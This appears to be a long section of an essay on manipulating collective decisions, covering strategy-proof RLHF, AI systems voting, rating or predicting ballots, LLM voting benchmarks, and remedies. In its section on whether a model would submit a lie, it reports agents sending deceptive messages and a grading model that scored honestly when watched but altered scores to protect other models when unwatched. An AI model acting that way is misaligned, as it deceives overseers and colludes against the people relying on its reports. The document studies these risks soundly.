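Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask whether any training method can remove the incentive to lie. In their model, each of k annotators compares n fixed pairs of responses. Each annotator values a response as a weighted sum of d known features, using private weights. Honest annotators choose at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry formula for their true weights. A strategic annotator picks false weights and answers as someone with those weights would. A method is strategy-proof if false weights never raise an annotator's expected utility, whatever data the others submit.

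An honest annotator sometimes picks the worse response by chance, so the definition compares ways of answering rather than single answers. If annotators could change single answers afterwards, correcting such a slip would count as manipulation. The definition covers someone who has seen all the other data, but not someone who chooses each answer deliberately, like the annotator who reported a cycle.

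Kleine Buening and colleagues show that two existing methods fail this test. Pessimistic Social Welfare maximises the annotators' average utility while allowing for estimation errors, and MaxMin-RLHF maximises the utility of the worst-off annotator. To see how Pessimistic Social Welfare fails, suppose response a scores 1/2 on each of two features, while response b scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. Annotator 1 cares only about the first feature and annotator 2 only about the second. If both are honest, a has a total utility of 1 and b has 3/4, so the system chooses a, which is worth 1/2 to annotator 1. If annotator 1 claims to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 1/2 and the system chooses b, which is worth 3/4 to annotator 1.

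An annotator's lie can harm others far more than it benefits the annotator. Suppose b is worth almost nothing to anyone, but scores very highly on a third feature that nobody cares about. One annotator gets a tiny benefit from b and nothing from a, while everyone else likes a. That annotator can make the system choose b by claiming to care only about the third feature, and to care about it as much as the model allows. These examples assume enough data to estimate everyone's reported weights exactly. They also concern methods that record which annotator gave which answer, so they don't directly apply to ordinary pooled training.

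Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k annotators, any strategy-proof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total welfare in the worst case, even with unlimited data. Their proof recasts an election as a training problem by giving each option its own feature, then applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. If the method always follows one annotator, that person's favourite may be worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while another option is worth nearly 1 to all k annotators. Choosing an annotator at random doesn't help if everyone has a different favourite but the same second choice, which they like almost as much.

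To get around this result, they assume that the system can adjust each feature independently of the others. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, first estimates each annotator's weights separately, with a margin of error. For every combination of weights within these margins, it then takes each feature's median weight across annotators. It chooses the behaviour with the best worst-case performance over these sets of medians.

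When the weights are exact, this amounts to a majority vote on whether to turn each feature up or down, and nobody can gain by voting against their own preference. An annotator may gain by exaggerating when the weights are estimated, because estimation error could give a weight close to zero the wrong sign. The gain is at most proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors, where κ is smaller when the annotator's questions better cover everything the system might do. Quadrupling the number of answers per annotator halves this bound.

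The loss of average welfare is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where the second term again depends on the questions asked. More annotators reduce the first term but increase the second. With ten times as many annotators, each has to answer a hundred times as many questions to keep the second term unchanged.

These guarantees depend on strong assumptions. They require features that can be adjusted independently, which is hard for features such as length and detail. The welfare bound also requires the median weight to approach the average as the number of annotators grows. The proof derives this from a limit on how widely weights vary, but that limit isn't enough if opinions are lopsided. If 60 per cent of annotators give a feature a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it +3, the average is 0.6, but the median stays at −1 however many people take part. Kleine Buening and colleagues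 offer proofs but no experiments, so it is unknown how the algorithm would perform on a real chatbot.

A false comparison takes an annotator no more effort than a true one. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (2020), Fickinger, Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Russell studied a robot that assists several people after watching them make choices for themselves. Anyone who misleads the robot by choosing something they dislike has to live with the consequences, which reduces the incentive to mislead.

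### What being last means in training

An answer's position in the training data matters little, because the loss is a sum over all the comparisons and developers usually shuffle them. An annotator therefore gains nothing merely by submitting on the last day. The advantage of a last participant comes from seeing the other annotators' data or the model trained on it.

Under the conditions of the Borda theorem, anyone who can query the reward model learns the order of the options, and the differences in reward show how close the contest is. Chatbot Arena publishes a similar scoreboard. Someone who sees only the chatbot's preferred response learns which option is winning. As an earlier section explained, that can be enough to manipulate Borda safely if the count already includes that person's sincere answers.

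Annotators don't usually choose their questions, however, and each may answer only a few. If the fifth committee member answered only one of the six questions, B would win whatever the answer, because the other four members give B 9 wins and A only 7. Manipulation also takes more people in a larger group. With a thousand annotators of each of the five types, B would lead A by 1,000 wins, and 501 people would have to bury B completely to put A ahead.

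Developers often train in rounds, collecting new comparisons of the latest model's responses each time. Annotators in later rounds know more about the earlier answers, but only those in the final round know that nobody can respond to theirs. Early annotators have a different advantage, because their answers affect which responses the model produces and therefore which pairs later annotators compare. In the colour example, first-round answers that made green rare would help blue in the second round.

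Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a 2024 paper by Hao and Duan on annotators who give feedback one after another. The paper's method gradually identifies the most accurate annotator and adjusts each annotator's weight to encourage truthful answers. Hao and Duan assume that annotators want to influence the estimated rewards, whereas a real manipulator would care about what the trained system does.

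### Evidence from experiments

There seems to be no published experiment from 2025 or 2026 that measures how strategic annotators affect a trained system. The argument that they could do harm is theoretical, but researchers have measured the effects of unreliable answers.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from RLHF data. This shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale and, for 18.6 per cent of prompts, reversed the majority's judgement of whether something was harmful. The results can therefore depend heavily on whose answers a developer keeps, although inconsistency isn't evidence of lying.

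Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, corrupted growing shares of the comparisons used to train reward models with 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal fell by half. A strategic annotator might need far fewer wrong labels, since two well-chosen false answers out of 30 changed the winner in the committee's close contest. Wu also found that the reward models' accuracy on standard pairwise tests hardly changed as the signal weakened, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the damage.

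## When an AI system supplies one of the inputs

In RLHF, people's judgements shape an AI system, but an AI system can also supply judgements. It can vote alongside people, fill in ballots for people who didn't vote, rate responses for training, or turn everyone's comments into a final proposal. Its opportunities to manipulate the result depend on how many inputs it controls and what it knows about the others.

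### Four roles

An AI system with its own ballot is in the same position as any other participant. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) reports 999 games that each began with seven language models. The models talk in pairs, make speeches and vote to remove one player at a time. When two are left, the five eliminated models choose the winner. They vote privately, so none of them is a last participant in the full sense, one who votes after seeing every other ballot. A model would be in that position if a committee pasted everyone else's ballots into its prompt and then asked for the deciding vote.

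A system that predicts absent people's ballots can control many reports at once. *Generative AI voting* (2026) used language models to emulate more than 50,000 voters in 363 real elections, and studied what happens when AI representatives vote for people who abstain. If 400 of a town's 1,000 voters turn out and a model fills in the other 600 ballots, most of the ballots come from the model. If the organiser runs the model after those 400 people have voted, their ballots may also be part of its input.

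A model can also rate responses for training in place of human annotators. If it supplies every comparison, no other rater can outvote it. If a developer averages several raters' scores, a rater can pull the average toward their own view by exaggerating. In an example from *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), one rater thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. An honest score makes the average 5, while a score of 0 lowers it to 4. The paper warns that developers often can't guarantee that raters won't know each other's views.

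A system that reads every input and writes the final proposal has the most control. *Social Choice and AI*, a Harvard lecture (Procaccia, 2026), describes a method of this kind called generative social choice. People answer a survey, and a language model predicts how satisfied each person would be with a given statement. The model also writes a statement that makes the r-th highest satisfaction within a chosen group as high as possible. With r = 3, a statement that five people would rate 9, 7, 6, 2 and 1 scores 6, while a statement rated 8, 8, 3, 3 and 3 scores only 3. The method's guarantees assume that the model does both tasks perfectly. A model biased toward one side could write a slanted statement and then overestimate how much people would like it.

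| Role | Does it see the other inputs? | Can anyone respond? | How much weight does it have? | Does it control several reports? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casts its own ballot | Only if the organiser shows them | Not if it votes last | One ballot | Only if copies of it hold several seats |
| Predicts absent people's ballots | Only if it runs after the others vote | Only if those people can correct the predictions | One ballot for each absent person | Yes |
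| Rates responses for training | Not necessarily | The developer can check ratings and retrain | Anything up to all the ratings | Yes, often thousands |
| Writes the final proposal | Yes | Only if people can amend or reject the draft | It determines the text | It doesn't need to |

### Six premises

The argument that an AI system with its own ballot would manipulate a vote has six premises:

1. The system prefers some results to others.
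2. It sees the other reports before submitting its own.
3. The rule is manipulable.
4. The other reports leave room for a profitable lie.
5. The system can find such a lie.
6. It is willing to submit it.

If all six are true, the system submits a profitable manipulation. A poll or a running total can give it enough information, but seeing every report removes the risk that the lie will backfire.

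The organiser decides whether the AI system sees the other ballots and which rule applies. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a last participant can sometimes manipulate most rules that allow three or more possible winners. An organiser may put an AI system last because it can read all the ballots and respond within seconds, or because someone wants it to break a deadlock.

Even in a small group, a voter often cannot gain by lying. Suppose five people rank three options at random and use plurality with a fixed tie-break. For a given voter, the other four can name their favourites in 81 ways. Averaged over the possible tie-breaks, the voter can gain by lying in only five of these, or about 6 per cent. An AI system that votes in thousands of small decisions would still encounter many such cases, and it could check every decision for them with very little computation.

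### Whether a model prefers some results

A system has a preference here if it consistently acts to bring about one result instead of another. A language model can therefore have a preference about which applicant a committee hires, even if it doesn't care about the result in the way a person does.

Murphy's games provide some evidence of such preferences. A model was 8.3 percentage points more likely to vote for a finalist from its own provider than models from other providers were (95 per cent confidence interval 4.7 to 11.8). Majority voting between two finalists is strategy-proof, so these votes are better evidence of what the models favour than votes among three or more options would be.

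The effect was largest for OpenAI's models, at 15.7 points. The estimates for Google, xAI and Anthropic were 10.4, 7.5 and 3.7 points, but none was statistically distinguishable from zero. The players had anonymous names, so a model may have favoured a familiar style of argument without identifying its source. The games had low stakes, and Murphy cautions that the models might behave differently in more serious settings.

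A model can also get its preferences from someone else. If a user tells an AI agent how they rank four proposals and asks it to get them the best possible result, the agent has a ranking to pursue even if it would otherwise be indifferent. The objection therefore applies more strongly to a model that an organiser appoints as a neutral voter than to one that represents an interested party.

### Whether a model can find the lie

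*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this ability. In each election, a model receives its true ranking, the other four voters' ballots, the voting rule and the tie-break rule, and must return a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have submitted, up to 120 rankings or 32 sets of approved options. It records the result of voting sincerely, every insincere ballot that would give the model a better result, and the best achievable result, so nobody has to judge the model's explanation.

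The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland, with three, four or five options. Each combination of rule and number of options has 20 elections that the model can manipulate and 20 that it can't, for a total of 600. Because half the elections are manipulable by design, the benchmark doesn't measure how often opportunities to manipulate arise.

It has five main measures:

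- how often a model finds a profitable lie when one exists
- how often it gets the best achievable result in those elections
- how often it submits an insincere ballot that fails to help although another would have worked
- how often it submits an insincere ballot when no lie can help
- how often its answer isn't a valid ballot

Four versions of the prompt test how much the wording matters. One asks the model for a sincere vote, one asks it to get the best winner it can, one reminds it that honest voting is important, and one tells it to act as an expert in voting theory. The full experiment would produce 9,600 responses across four models.

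Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues haven't published any of those responses. Their results are baselines, which they calculated by exhaustive search. Always voting sincerely finds none of the profitable lies, and the search program finds all of them. Picking a valid ballot at random succeeds in 22 per cent of the manipulable elections:

| Rule | Success rate of a random ballot | Average gain from the best ballot, in places on the voter's ranking |
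|---|---|---|
| Borda | 13% | 1.32 |
| Approval | 19% | 1.10 |
| Copeland | 22% | 1.25 |
| Plurality | 27% | 1.32 |
| Instant runoff | 30% | 1.32 |

A rule can be easy to manipulate even if random ballots rarely succeed. Borda has the lowest success rate for random ballots, yet the neural networks described earlier learned to manipulate it very profitably. Few ballots work, but one that buries the strongest rival usually does.

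Two of the benchmark's definitions could make models look more dishonest than they are. The benchmark counts any ranking that differs from the true one as insincere, so a model that swaps its last two options under plurality counts as attempting manipulation, although only first place affects the result. Under approval voting, the benchmark treats approving the top half of the options, rounded up, as the only sincere ballot. A model that approves only its favourite therefore counts as insincere, even though it hasn't misstated the order of any two options.

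No published results seem to exist for language models on this task. A system that can run code could find the lie with a short program that tries every ballot, instead of reasoning it out. The benchmark asks models to return only a ballot and limits them to 256 tokens (short pieces of text), so a poor score would be weak evidence about how well a system that can run code would do.

### Language models in matching markets

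The best available evidence on how models report their preferences comes from matching, a different kind of collective decision. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) studied markets that match five applicants with five places, such as jobs or schools. A language model represented each applicant and submitted a ranking of the places. The agents knew everyone's true preferences but not what the others would report, so none had the advantage of reporting last. Hoshino and colleagues ran each combination of market, preferences and model 100 times, using GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

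Some procedures reward applicants for lying about their preferences, and others don't. Under the Boston mechanism, each place goes to the highest-priority applicant who ranks it first, and these decisions are final. Suppose an applicant likes X best and Y second, but has low priority for X. If they rank X first, they may be rejected, and Y may already have gone to someone else. Ranking Y first can secure it.

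Under deferred acceptance, places accept applicants only provisionally. An applicant turned down by X can still displace someone with lower priority at Y, so no applicant can gain by lying. A variant called EADA reruns deferred acceptance after removing certain applications that displaced someone else but were eventually rejected. This can give applicants better places, but it also lets them gain by lying in some cases.

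The prompts described each procedure without naming it or indicating whether honesty was the best strategy. On two sets of preferences that an earlier experiment had tested on people, the models reported truthfully 95 per cent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 per cent for people. Under EADA, the rates were 87 per cent for the models and about 70 per cent for people. The models misreported far more often under the Boston mechanism.

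The models' high honesty under deferred acceptance could reflect either a commitment to telling the truth or a recognition that lying wouldn't help. The Boston results favour the second explanation, because the same models often lied when lying could help. The models' reasoning also sometimes named the procedures and their best strategies, although the prompts didn't include this information, so the models may have relied partly on what they had learned about these procedures in training.

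The models sometimes gave untruthful reports even when lying could not help them. Another procedure, top trading cycles, in effect lets applicants exchange priorities, and no applicant can gain by lying under it. Even so, Gemini was usually truthful only 70 to 90 per cent of the time. Truthful reports were also about four percentage points less common when the prompt described a job market than when it described schools or nurseries, although the underlying problem was the same.

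In an exploratory analysis, Hoshino and colleagues compared each agent's place with the one it would have received if everyone had been truthful. Agents that lied often did better under the Boston mechanism, but under EADA few did better and many did worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of an agent's own lie, because other agents may have lied in the same trial.

GPT-5.2 ran with its extended reasoning switched off, so the experiment may underestimate how well it can find profitable lies.

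### Whether a model would submit the lie

A model trained to be honest might refuse to submit a false ballot even if it knew the ballot would work. In Opper's *Is it justifiable for an AI to choose an answer*, an online debate between six models, all six said that an AI shouldn't abandon its own judgement to win a vote. GPT-5.4 called doing so "strategic conformity, not honest deliberation".

A model's stated commitment to honesty may not predict its behaviour. Shi, Zhang and colleagues, in *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, placed GPT-5.4 agents in a simulation where they gathered resources and exchanged messages. The prompts didn't mention deception or strategy. Even when the agents' goals were fully aligned, 29 per cent of their messages were deceptive, compared with 22 per cent when the agents were competing. These rates are for messages, so they don't show how often the model would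 misreport in a vote, but they do weaken the case for relying on its stated principles.

Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers led by Dawn Song at Berkeley asked a model to grade other AI models. In some cases, the model pretended to grade accurately when it thought people were watching, then altered the scores when it thought they weren't. Song told Fortune that the prompt didn't mention protecting other models. If a rater behaves this way, openly checking its scores could make it seem more reliable than it is.

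Honesty training may also leave it unclear how a model should vote on someone's behalf. A ballot can be a statement of what the user wants or a strategic move to get it. An agent that always reports sincerely can put its user at a disadvantage against users whose agents misreport. According to research that Hoshino and colleagues cite, honest people similarly lose out to strategic ones under the Boston mechanism. Users who notice this disadvantage have a reason to choose agents that misreport or instruct their agents to do so.

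The argument is therefore strongest for an agent that represents an interested user, sees the other ballots and is told to get the best result. It is weaker for a model that an organiser asks for an impartial opinion, since there is only indirect evidence that such a model would favour one result and lie to secure it.

### Honest errors in predicted ballots

A false report from an AI system may also be unintentional. Yang, Dailisan and colleagues found in *LLM Voting* that the votes of two older models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, changed with the voting method and the order of the options. *Generative AI voting* found more inconsistency with complex preferential ballots than with simple majority votes. It found better results with equal shares, a proportional budgeting method that gives each voter an equal part of the money to spend on projects they support.

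Errors matter most when a system predicts many people's ballots. Procaccia illustrates this with a 2019 project by Lee and colleagues for 412 Food Rescue, an organisation that redistributes donated food. The project involved 23 people: three employees, six donors, eight representatives of recipient organisations and six volunteers. They compared possible recipients for a donation, and the system used their answers to model each person's priorities. When a donation arrives, the system predicts how each person would rank the recipients and combines the predicted rankings.

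The system describes each possible recipient x by a list of features and gives person i a matching list of weights, βᵢ. Multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results gives the average value of x to that person, written βᵢ·x. The actual value varies around this average with a normal distribution of variance 1/2. The difference between two values then has a variance of 1, so the probability that person i prefers x to y is

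Φ(βᵢ·x − βᵢ·y),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If x's average value is higher by 1, the person prefers it 84 per cent of the time.

Anyone who lies while the system is learning has to do so before knowing which donations will arrive. The same false weights then apply to every later decision, so the person can't bury a different rival each time, as someone who controls the predictions can.

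To study prediction errors, Procaccia uses the Mallows model, in which a predicted ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. A ranking with d such pairs has probability proportional to φ^d, where φ is between 0 and 1. With three options and φ = 0.5, the prediction is exactly right 38 per cent of the time and completely reversed 5 per cent of the time. According to a theorem stated informally in the lecture, errors of this kind are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true Borda scores are far enough apart.

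The theorem works because independent errors tend to cancel. Suppose a model predicts the ballots of 1,000 absent voters, of whom 550 rank the options A>B>C>D and 450 rank them B>A>C>D. With correct predictions, A beats B by 2,550 points to 2,450. For simplicity, suppose the model's only error is to swap A and B, with an independent 10 per cent chance on each ballot. A's average lead falls from 100 points to 80, with a standard deviation of about 19. A would lose the lead less than once in 10,000 such elections.

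If the errors all favour B, far fewer of them can change the result. Swapping A and B on 51 of the ballots that should put A first makes B win by two points. Such one-sided errors can arise without anyone intending to manipulate the result. Stanford APARC describes an experiment from the last week of campaigning for Japan's February 2026 general election, in which the party that chatbots suggested depended on which sources they could access. If many predicted ballots come from the same model with the same sources, their errors may all favour the same option.

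Deliberate lies can change the winner with even fewer ballots. If someone changes 26 of the A>B>C>D ballots to B>C>D>A, B wins by 2,476 points to 2,472, whereas random errors on about 100 ballots would almost never have changed the winner. Borda's robustness to random noise therefore doesn't protect it from a predictor that favours one result. The theorem also doesn't cover close contests, where a last participant with a single ballot has the best chance of changing the winner.

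### Changing who and what is counted

People can influence a collective decision without casting a false ballot. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, considers AI systems meant to follow the combined values of a society. He defines manipulation as any action that changes those combined values in a way the person acting prefers. This definition is much broader than the one in voting theory and includes education and honest persuasion, so manipulation in his sense isn't always wrong.

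Baum distinguishes three things that someone can manipulate: standing, or whose values count; measurement, or how the system finds out what those values are; and aggregation, or how it combines them. People can interfere when they design the system or while it is in use:

| | In the design | In use |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | Count only one's allies | Kill or intimidate rivals |
| Measurement | Ask loaded questions | Force rivals to adopt other values |
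| Aggregation | Draw districts to favour one side | (none) |

He leaves the last cell empty because he treats any change to how the system combines values, even one made by a hacker, as a change to its design. Misreporting one's own preferences belongs under measurement in use.

Some of these methods can have much larger effects than a false ballot. In one of Baum's examples, a country builds a powerful AI system that follows the values of everyone alive. A rival then kills that country's population, and the system follows the survivors' values. The attack would work even if every report the system used were sincere and it combined them with a strategy-proof rule.

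Designers can influence the result without breaking any rules. Several ways of deciding whose values count may be ethically defensible, and designers can pick the one most likely to produce the result they want. Baum points out that they can't avoid this choice by asking society to vote on it, because they would first have to decide who could vote and how to count the ballots.

AI systems could make standing easier to manipulate. Baum notes that if they have votes of their own, someone could dominate the count by copying the software onto more machines. In the hiring committee, two extra copies of the fifth member's sincere ballot were enough to elect A. If an AI system held that seat and two copies of it joined the committee, the three could elect A by voting sincerely, and a rule against burying B would not prevent this.

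Copies can also share a weakness. Baum warns that a single attack could change the values of many identical systems. Someone without a vote who found a misleading input that worked on one of them could then control many ballots.

People who assign roles to AI systems make similar choices. Giving absent voters AI representatives changes who takes part, and choosing the model that predicts their ballots changes how the organiser measures their preferences. When a model writes the final proposal, its developer's decisions affect how it combines everyone's views. None of this requires anyone to report a false preference, so checking only for dishonest ballots would miss it.

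## Ways to remove the advantage, and what each costs

Most ways of restraining the last participant also deprive everyone else of something, such as information, freedom of expression or a predictable result. Whether a remedy is worth that loss depends on how much harm the manipulation does.

### Whether manipulation is worth preventing

In *The Limits of Vulnerability to Manipulation as an Argument for Electoral Reform*, Laiho (2026) reviews the main objections to manipulation, several of which go back to Mark Satterthwaite's 1973 doctoral thesis. Manipulation gives more influence to people who have better information or more time to use it. Laiho cites research by Eggers and Vivyan that found richer and older voters tend to have the advantage. Manipulation also distorts the record of what people want. When the fifth member of the hiring committee buried B, that member's ballot ranked C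 and D above B, and nobody who consults the ballots later can tell that this ranking was false. People also waste effort guessing how others will vote and hiding their own preferences.

Dowding and van Hees (2006), in *In Praise of Manipulation*, reply that some manipulation is sincere. In the US presidential election of 2000, some people who preferred Ralph Nader voted for Al Gore because Nader could not win. Given the realistic choices, they did want Gore to win. Burying doesn't fit this defence, since the fifth member ranked C and D above B without wanting either of them to win. Dowding and van Hees also think the chance to manipulate encourages people to learn about the voting system and about each other. They argue that if anything is wrong, it is unequal information, not manipulation itself. A fixed last place creates that inequality, so even their defence gives a group some reason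 to remove the fixed place.

Strategic voting may also let people express how strongly they feel, which a ranking leaves out. Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, simulated Borda elections with 201 voters and three options. Each voter had a rough estimate of the totals and lied when the expected gain was large enough. In nearly all settings, the option with the highest total utility won more often than when everyone voted sincerely. A voter who likes their second choice almost as much as their first has little reason to bury it, so options with intense support lose fewer points to burying. But strategic voting made a Condorcet winner less likely to win, and when burying was the only lie available, it helped only if strength of feeling was closely linked to how voters ranked the options.

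Ianovski, Teplova and Kuka (2022), in *Welfare effects of strategic voting under scoring rules*, studied a case much closer to a last participant's. One voter, usually in a group of ten, knew every other ballot and cast the one that served them best. They measured welfare by the winner's average place on the sincere rankings, its place on the least satisfied voter's ranking, and a compromise between the two. Manipulation almost always reduced welfare. The loss under Borda was noticeable, though much smaller than under rules that penalise last places heavily. With rankings drawn from a figure-skating event in which one skater was clearly the best, a single manipulator remained a threat under Borda until there were about 50 judges.

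These results are compatible because Lehtinen's voters all had similar information and could all lie, so their lies partly offset one another, whereas Ianovski and colleagues gave one voter an advantage. Ianovski and colleagues' measures also ignore how strongly voters feel. In the hiring committee, burying B gets an applicant with 10 points on the sincere rankings hired instead of B, who has 11, and three of the five members prefer B. Total utility may still rise if the other two care far more about the choice, but nobody can tell from the ballots whether they do.

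In large electorates, the losses are usually small. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* (2012) tested coalitions of ten under Borda against 100 or more honest voters. The winner's score among the honest voters fell by an average of at most about 4 per cent, because a small coalition can usually elect only an option that many other people also like. In the hiring committee, the four honest members gave B 9 points and A 7, so electing A instead of B was a loss of 22 per cent. The case for prevention is therefore strongest in small groups where one participant regularly knows more than the others.

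### Hiding the other reports

A committee can keep every ballot hidden until all of them are in by using a locked box, if everyone trusts the person with the key. A commit-then-reveal scheme works without a trusted keeper:

1. Each participant writes down their ballot, their name and a long random number, and runs the text through a cryptographic hash function. This produces a short code from which nobody can feasibly recover the text, and nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code.
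2. Everyone publishes their code before a deadline.
3. After the deadline, everyone publishes their ballot and random number.
4. Anyone can recompute the codes, and the organiser counts only the ballots that match.

The random number is necessary because four options allow only 24 rankings. Without it, a colleague could compute all 24 codes and see which one matched. Including the name stops a participant from copying someone else's code and later repeating their ballot.

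The scheme can't force anyone to carry out the third step. Suppose the fifth committee member has falsely committed to A>C>D>B, and the other four then reveal their ballots. If those ballots are as expected, revealing the lie elects A. But if the second member has changed their ranking to C>B>A>D, as in an earlier example, revealing it would elect C. The fifth member can then claim to have lost the random number. Without the fifth ballot, B and C tie on 8 points and alphabetical order elects B, the same result as an honest vote, so the fifth member is no worse off for having lied.

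The organiser can discourage participants from withholding their ballots by charging a fine or requiring a deposit. Alternatively, participants can encrypt their ballots so that several trustees can open them together, although the trustees could then conspire to read them early. Under Borda, a participant can't gain by withholding a sincere ballot. Laiho notes that this is true of all positional rules, while Condorcet rules sometimes reward people for not voting.

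Sealed ballots don't help much when people can guess what is in them. Ianovski and colleagues point out that someone may be able to learn how others plan to rank job applicants just by asking during a coffee break. The coalitions in *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* knew only the statistical pattern of voters' preferences. In one set of simulations with six options, ten manipulators facing 100 honest voters had a 68 per cent chance of electing the option that was second in the electorate's underlying ranking.

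A Borda voter has to know about half the ballots before any lie is safe, so a leak of a few ballots is less serious if the manipulator refuses to take risks. A manipulator who is willing to take risks needs to know fewer ballots.

Banning discussion before the vote would make votes harder to predict, but it could also make people less honest. Laiho describes a disagreement about this. Dryzek and List argue that discussion discourages lying because people caught lying lose their colleagues' trust. Nurmi replies that honest discussion gives manipulators the information they need.

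Secrecy also prevents useful coordination. In an open vote, someone whose favourite has no support can break a tie between the two leaders, but with sealed ballots they may waste their vote. Commit-then-reveal adds a second round, and honest participants may forget to take part in it or lose the random numbers they need to reveal their votes.

### Making the last place unpredictable

A committee that wants to keep voting openly can draw the order by lot. Over many decisions, every member votes last equally often, but in any one decision, whoever votes last still has the advantage.

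A member may be able to manipulate the result without voting last. Suppose the fifth committee member votes fourth, with one colleague left to vote, and ties go to the alphabetically first option. Whichever colleague is left, the member has an insincere ballot that elects A if that colleague votes sincerely. Against any fixed ballot from the colleague, it also does no worse than a sincere ballot would. For example, if the colleague who ranks the applicants B>A>C>D votes last, the member can submit A>D>C>B. If the others vote sincerely, the member can therefore manipulate the result in at least two draws out of five. But a colleague who votes last can retaliate. In this example, the ballot B>C>D>A would elect B by 9 points to 8.

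Another approach is to keep the order free and close the vote at a random moment that nobody knows in advance. A participant who waits for the other ballots then risks missing the deadline. Let q be the probability that voting closes during the wait, G the gain from lying with full information instead of voting sincerely at once, and L the loss from not voting at all. Waiting pays if

(1 − q)G > qL.

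If q is 10 per cent, the risk deters only people who would lose more than nine times as much by missing the vote as they could gain by lying. It doesn't deter the fifth committee member, because B wins whether that member votes sincerely or doesn't vote, so L is zero.

Waiting is even less risky if participants can revise their ballots. A member can vote early and update their ballot whenever someone else votes, and whoever makes the last revision before closing has the advantage. Random closing can also exclude honest people who are slow to vote. An organiser can avoid this by guaranteeing a minimum voting period and closing the vote at a random time after it.

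### Narrower ballots and scales

Burying requires a ballot that ranks several candidates, so the hiring committee can prevent it by asking only for first choices. But the committee then loses information about everyone's other preferences. In the simulations by Ianovski and colleagues, plurality, which counts only first choices, was one of the few rules under which manipulation often improved welfare, but even then it usually produced the worst results. Rules that counted only the top five places also did badly as the number of options grew.

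Asking voters to approve exactly half the options was a better compromise in some settings. It often gave the best results with a manipulator present when the simulations placed voters and options at random in a space and voters preferred nearby options. Options near the centre were in most voters' top halves, so the manipulator could do little more than choose among them.

Even so, a voter can lie on this kind of ballot. If the hiring committee's members each approve two applicants, A and B tie, as in the earlier example. If ties go to B, the fifth member can elect A by approving A and D. Under ordinary approval voting, the fifth member wouldn't need to approve D, but voting last would still be an advantage.

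For numerical decisions, a group can limit the range of the scale. In an earlier example, four people reported 4, 5, 5 and 6, and the fifth moved the average to 6 by reporting 10. On a scale from 3 to 7, the fifth person could raise the average only to 5.4, compared with 5.2 for a sincere report. But a participant who wants 9 can't report it, and the group can't choose anything above 7. Taking the median instead of the average avoids this restriction and, if preferences are single-peaked, removes the reward for exaggerating.

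### Limiting weight

An organiser can also give less weight to a late or well-informed source. Suppose the fifth committee ballot has a weight of w. If the member buries B in last place, A has 7 + 3w points and B has 9, so A wins outright only if w is more than two-thirds. At half weight, B wins by 9 to 8.5. But half weight also halves the effect of the member's honest ballots, and a smaller lead for B could still be overturned.

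Caps also limit the damage when several people manipulate together. With m options, one Borda ballot can widen the gap between two options by at most m−1 points, so a coalition with c ballots can elect its favourite only if that option trails the honest voters' winner by at most c(m−1) points. *Bayesian Vote Manipulation* gives a more general version of this bound. In the simulations with six options and ten manipulators, increasing the number of honest voters from 100 to 500 cut the manipulators' chance of success from 68 to 8 per cent and the average welfare loss from 4 to about 0.1 per cent.

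A cap has to apply to whoever controls the reports. If it applies to each account, a company with three AI agents on a committee has three capped votes. Identity checks can reveal who owns an account, but they reduce privacy and may exclude people who lack the right documents. Treating similar reports as one source avoids identity checks but penalises people who happen to agree. In AI training, a cap on each annotator can work alongside the strategy-proof methods described earlier, which reduce the reward for lying but also lower average welfare.

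### Adding chance

Hartman and colleagues suggest that a little randomness could eliminate every safe manipulation. With a small probability, the organiser draws a ballot at random and elects its first choice. Otherwise, plurality or some other rule decides. They argue that lying always carries a risk because the draw might pick the liar's own ballot.

The argument works under plurality because an insincere vote names a false first choice, which the draw could elect. But a small risk may not deter anyone. Suppose one of five voters can certainly replace their worst option, worth 0 to them, with their second choice, worth half as much as their favourite, by voting insincerely. An honest vote is better for them only if p is more than five-sixths.

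Under Borda, the argument fails, because burying a rival doesn't change a voter's first choice. The fifth committee member's sincere ballot and the false ballot A>C>D>B both put A first, so if the draw picks either of them, A wins. With p at 10 per cent, the chances are:

| Fifth member's ballot | A wins | B wins |
|---|---|---|
| A>B>C>D (sincere) | 4% | 96% |
| A>C>D>B | 94% | 6% |

The lie doesn't affect the random draw and helps whenever the Borda count decides, so it is both profitable and safe for a last participant, contrary to the general claim. The draw also doesn't increase the number of ballots that are enough for a safe lie under Borda, because the lie in the earlier proof swaps the bottom two options and so also leaves the first choice unchanged.

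A different draw can make burying risky. The organiser picks one ballot and two options at random, and elects whichever of the two that ballot ranks higher. Every false ranking reverses at least one pair, so any lie could now give the voter a worse result. If the fifth member buries B and their ballot is drawn, B loses when paired with C or D, even though the member prefers B to both.

The risk is still too small to matter much. Suppose the member values A at 3, B at 2, C at 1 and D at 0, and ties go to B, so that only moving B to last place elects A. The member gains 1 by lying when the Borda count decides. When the draw decides, it picks the member's ballot one time in five and each of the two pairs that the lie reverses one time in six, and the member then loses 1 or 2. The average loss is 0.1, so the member gains on average by lying unless the draw decides more than 91 per cent of the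 time.

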